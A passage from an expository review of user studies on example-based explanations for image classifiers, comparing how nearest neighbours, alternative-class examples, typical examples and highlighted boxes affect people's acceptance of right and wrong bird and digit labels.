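In the last block, the group shown neighbours averaged 1.5 more correct predictions than the group without them. But the classifier was correct on 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so anyone who always predicted that it would be correct would have scored 14. The group shown neighbours barely beat that score, and the other group fell below it even after feedback on 40 photographs.

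People apparently used the neighbours as a vote. They gained most on photographs whose neighbours mainly matched the classifier's answer, and tended to do worse than the other group when few neighbours matched it. This strategy is sensible, but it only works if the classifier usually agrees with the neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so it might work better on an ordinary sample.

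The neighbours also came from a different space than the one the classifier used. A network turned each photograph into 4,096 activations, which a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, used to classify it. To find neighbours, the researchers compressed the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for mapping complex data, and took the four closest points on the map. Two dimensions can't preserve all the distances in a 4,096-dimensional space, so some of these photographs may not have been near neighbours in the original space. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would predict the classifier's decisions from its real neighbours.

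Unexpectedly, participants became less accurate at labelling the photographs themselves once they were shown neighbours. In the first block, before they saw any neighbours, they were right 98.9% of the time about whether a photograph was about baseball. This fell to 92.4% and then 93.4% once the neighbours appeared, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98%. On two photographs, only 73% and 56% of the people with neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those without.

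Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours changed how people perceived the photograph, so that they began to judge it as the network would. Some people may also have confused the two questions, since they answered both about the same photograph. In either case, showing a birdwatcher neighbours that help them predict the network's answer may make them worse at naming the bird. People shown neighbours were slightly less confident in their predictions than those without (4.75 against 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7), despite being more accurate, so the neighbours did not make them overconfident.

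### Accepting or rejecting a bird's name

Nguyen and colleagues had people decide whether to accept a classifier's label, which is closer to the choice the birdwatcher faces. The participants, who were not bird experts, each judged 30 photographs from the CUB collection. The researchers drew equal numbers of right and wrong labels for the test, and about 60 people tested each kind of explanation. All participants saw the classifier's confidence and, before each decision, six typical photographs of the species it had named. The group with no explanation saw nothing more. The k-NN group also saw up to five of the query's nearest neighbours, and the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr groups saw five photographs with boxes around the patches the classifier had matched.

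| Explanation | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| k-NN | 33.2% | 96.3% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr | 50.3% | 84.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr | **53.5%** | 86.0% | **69.7%** |

(The k-NN group's 96.3% and the EMD-Corr group's 50.3% follow from the other published figures.)

In the table, people who saw k-NN neighbours accepted more of both the correct and the wrong labels than people who saw no explanation, and the two groups' overall accuracy was within a percentage point. The neighbours seem to have made people more willing to accept labels without making them much better or worse at telling right from wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say that k-NN explanations tend to "fool" users into trusting wrong decisions, but this description leaves out the increase in correct labels accepted.

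How much this matters depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the study it was wrong half the time, but on the full set of test birds these classifiers are wrong only about 15% of the time. At that error rate, if people kept rejecting right and wrong labels at the rates in the table, k-NN users would be right about 87% of the time, users with no explanation 83% and CHM-Corr users 81%. Someone who accepted every label would be right 85% of the time. The order reverses because rejecting correct labels becomes the more common mistake. These are rough estimates, since people might behave differently if errors were rarer. But they suggest that CHM-Corr's advantage depends on errors being common, or on a missed error being much worse than a false alarm.

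The researchers also calculated how accurate the results would be if the classifier's most confident answers stood and people decided the rest, which are the harder photographs. On birds, this arrangement with CHM-Corr was 0.77 points more accurate than the classifier alone, but with k-NN it was 0.74 points less accurate.

On ImageNet photographs, which mostly show familiar things, people with no explanation did best, at 81.6%. Those with k-NN neighbours did worst, at 75.8%, and the other explanations fell in between. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that people did better on ImageNet with neighbours than with no explanation. That study used one classifier for everyone, but in this one each group judged a different classifier's answers on different photographs. ResNet-50's mistakes may be easier to spot than those of the k-NN classifier. For the same reason, the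 gap between 33% and 41% in the bird comparison can't be credited to the neighbours alone.

### How a faithful neighbour misleads

Suppose the query shows a house sparrow with a smudge on its cheek, and a k-NN classifier labels it "tree sparrow" because most of the nearest photographs show tree sparrows in poor light. The screen displays five of them. They are a faithful explanation because they decided the vote. They also look like the query, and that resemblance caused the mistake.

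A viewer should let the neighbours change their mind only if neighbours look different when the label is right than when it is wrong. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after seeing them = odds before × P(similar-looking neighbours | right label) / P(similar-looking neighbours | wrong label).

Suppose the classifier is right 85% of the time, and similar-looking neighbours accompany 95% of its right labels and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing such neighbours raises the odds that a label is right from 5.67:1 to 6.33:1, which is a probability of 86%. Five matching photographs look like strong confirmation to the viewer, but they should raise the viewer's confidence by only about one percentage point.

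The bird study's choice of neighbours made this worse. Of the 20 photographs that voted, the k-NN screen showed only ones with the winning label. After a vote of 11 to 9, the only sign of disagreement would be a confidence score of 55%. Some of the harm may therefore come from hiding the neighbours with other labels rather than from showing neighbours.

In one case, the k-NN and CHM-Corr classifiers both mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four k-NN users who saw it accepted the label, while all three CHM-Corr users rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues found that the photographs in the k-NN explanations were less varied than those in the CHM-Corr explanations. More varied photographs give a viewer more chances to notice something that doesn't fit. They also suggest that people grew suspicious when some of CHM-Corr's boxes fell on the background. If so,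 the suspicion was reasonable, because the boxes showed that the match relied partly on something other than the bird.

Faithful neighbours are more useful when the viewer can see a problem that the network misses. Almost anyone can see that something is wrong when a greenfinch appears among the neighbours of a sparrow. Mistakes between similar species are harder to spot, because a beginner will often miss the same differences as the network. This may also explain why, in the skin-lesion survey, confidence rose most for the one wrong diagnosis.

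### Showing the likely alternatives

If similar photographs of the predicted species don't help people tell a right label from a wrong one, photographs of the other likely species might. In *PCNN* ("probable-class nearest neighbours"), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed showing the nearest training photograph from each of the classifier's most probable species. For a sparrow, the screen might show one tree sparrow, one house sparrow and three other small brown birds.

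The study compared this with the usual display of five photographs of the top species. Both groups judged birds from the CUB dataset, with 33 people in the first group and 27 in the second.

| Photographs shown | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the top species | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five likely species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

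When people saw only the top species, they rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels. For example, someone who sees a query labelled "Caspian tern" beside five Caspian terns may not know that other terns look almost identical. When people also saw alternative species, they rejected 27 percentage points more of the wrong labels but only 11 points more of the right ones. They had become more sceptical overall, but also better at telling wrong labels from right ones.

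Here too, half the sampled labels were wrong, although the classifier correctly labels 88.6% of the birds in the full test set. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates on the full set, the new display would reduce their accuracy from about 83% to 76%. The researchers warn against lowering confidence so far that it harms decisions. The display makes most sense when someone has already identified the doubtful cases, or when accepting a wrong label would have serious consequences.

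The method achieves this result while remaining faithful to the classifier. The species come from the classifier's own ranking, and the search for the nearest photograph of each species uses the classifier's last hidden layer. The viewer learns which alternatives the classifier ranked as most likely, as they should under Miller's account of contrastive explanation. There were few participants, though, and all came from the researchers' own institution.

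The same photographs can also improve the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, the comparator, to estimate whether two photographs show the same species. It compares the query with the nearest photograph of each of the ten most probable species, and the program multiplies its score by the classifier's original probability:

new score for species c = C_c(q) × S(q, x_c),

where C_c(q) is the probability of species c, x_c is its nearest photograph and S is the comparator's score. If the classifier gives tree sparrow 0.5 and house sparrow 0.3, and the comparator gives their photographs 0.4 and 0.9, the new scores are 0.20 and 0.27, so the label changes to house sparrow. On CUB, this raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%.

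The people in the study judged labels from this combined system, which used ten photographs in its computation but showed them only five. The comparator explains how the species were reordered, but not how the classifier first ranked them.

### Showing typical examples instead of near ones

Another way to expose a wrong label is to show what the predicted class normally looks like. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, returned to the Kannada digits with a method they call FGNS. It works as follows:

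1. For each class, find the image regions that matter most to the network. LIME finds candidate regions in 1,000 training images, and a second method, SAGE, keeps those that affect the network's confidence across the class. The researchers used seven regions per class.
2. Make a typical image P of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over its training images.
3. Score each training image N in the predicted class by how far it differs from P within those regions.
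4. Show the three images with the lowest scores.

The score is

L(N) = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖².

Mᵢ is a mask that equals 1 inside region i and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and ρ is a constant, which the researchers set to 1.

They compared FGNS with a twin system's neighbours in a study of 98 people. Participants judged 36 labels, half of them wrong.

| | Twin-system neighbours | FGNS |
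|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per label | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People with FGNS were faster and better at rejecting wrong labels, and just as willing to accept correct ones. The improvement is modest but attractive, because PCNN and CHM-Corr both made people reject more correct labels. Participants found the two kinds of example about equally helpful, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly.

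The gain makes the explanations somewhat less faithful, because the formula for L(N) doesn't include the query. One passage of the paper describes ranking every training image in the predicted class. The query then affects the result only by determining that class, so all queries labelled "4" get the same three images. Another passage describes re-ranking only images that are already neighbours of the query, in which case the query also determines the shortlist, but not the order within it.

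Ford and Keane's measurements show the trade-off. The FGNS examples were farther from the query than the twin system's neighbours, with an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92, but closer to the typical image, with 4.14 against 5.55. These distances probably compare pixels and not activation vectors, since the typical image consists of median pixels. The conclusion should also hold for the network's own measure, because the twin system already picks the training images whose contributions are most similar to the query's, so no other images from the same class can be closer.

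A network might misread a Kannada digit as a 6 because the digit resembles some badly written 6s in the training data. The twin system shows those badly written 6s. They are the best available clue to why the network made the mistake, but someone who can't read Kannada will probably accept the label. FGNS leaves these examples out and shows three neat 6s instead, so the same person sees that the query doesn't match and correctly rejects the label. However, the person learns nothing about why the network chose 6.

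A developer could check this by altering the query in ways that change its neighbours but not its label. The twin system's examples would change. If FGNS ranks the whole class, its examples would stay the same, so they can't explain that particular prediction. A caption could fairly describe them as typical 6s, judged by the areas that matter to the network, because the masks come from the network's responses. It would not be fair to claim that the network predicted a 6 because the user's digit is like these examples.

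It's also unclear how much FGNS benefits from using the network. Three neat digits from a textbook might work equally well, but the study had no group that saw them, and no group without examples. Someone who only wants to catch errors may not care where the examples come from, but a developer correcting the training data needs to see the badly written 6s. Showing both sets with separate captions would serve both purposes but make the screen busier.

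### Marking the matching parts

Boxes around matching parts show viewers where to look without changing which examples they see. Nguyen and colleagues showed the photographs from CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr to other groups with the boxes hidden. On birds, 69.7% of judgements were correct with boxes and 65.7% without them for CHM-Corr, compared with 67.6% and 64.1% for EMD-Corr. This is a better comparison than the one between k-NN and no explanation, because the classifier is the same with and without boxes. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. That fits the idea that boxes help mainly when people don't know which details matter, since people can find an object such as a lemon without them.

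Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, added boxes to the neighbours of an ordinary network. Their method finds the part of the query that contributes most to the predicted label, according to a heat map. It then searches the 50 nearest training images for the part with the most similar activations. To avoid irrelevant matches, it ignores any part less than a fifth as important as the most important part of the same image.

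To test whether such parts matter, the researchers hid them in the training images and trained the networks further. Accuracy fell more than when they hid random areas, which is evidence that the parts, as a group, are important to the network. But this result doesn't justify the researchers' description of a boxed part as the place where the network learned the feature, because the search measures similarity, not influence.

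In the user study, 163 participants each rated 24 wrong ImageNet labels and eight right ones. Every wrong label came with one neighbour, and half of these pairs had boxes. The boxes had no overall effect. After looking at the ratings, the researchers separated out the wrong labels that many people had considered fairly correct. One was "lemon", which the network had given to a pot pie decorated with lemons instead of the right label, "pot pie". In one of the two sets of images, people rated these labels as more correct with boxes (3.04) than without (2.83).

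Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting calibrates people's sense of how correct a label is. This is reasonable for the pie, because the box shows people that the network used the lemons, and there are lemons in the photograph. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers chose the ambiguous labels after the experiment, and the difference appeared in only one of the sets and was significant only on a one-sided test. They also acknowledge the ethical concern that highlighting could make wrong labels seem less wrong.

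Boxes seem to have made people more critical of wrong bird labels and slightly more accepting of a few wrong ImageNet labels. Both results can be right, because a box is useful when it exposes a poor match, such as a patch of sky, but it can also draw attention to a resemblance that makes an error look justified.

### Training the network on human judgements

All these changes alter what the person sees but keep the network the same. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, instead changed the network's representation, to help people classify new cases by comparing them with examples. They trained the representation on class labels and human answers to triplet tasks, so that it would separate the classes while placing inputs that people find similar close together. People found its nearest neighbours more similar to the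 new case than those from a representation trained only to classify. They also made more accurate decisions using these neighbours, with a gain of 17.8% on a task involving butterflies.

In the bird studies, by contrast, similar-looking neighbours went with accepting wrong labels. The difference may lie in how the examples are used. When a screen shows only neighbours from the predicted class, their resemblance to the query supports the label even if it is wrong. When people compare a query with labelled examples from several classes, they can choose the class whose example looks most like it. Their accuracy then depends on whether that example has the right label, and Liu and colleagues trained for both resemblance and correct labels.

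Because this method retrains the network, it can't explain a prediction that an earlier network has already made. But a birdwatcher who only wants to identify a sparrow could use these neighbours without seeing any network's answer.
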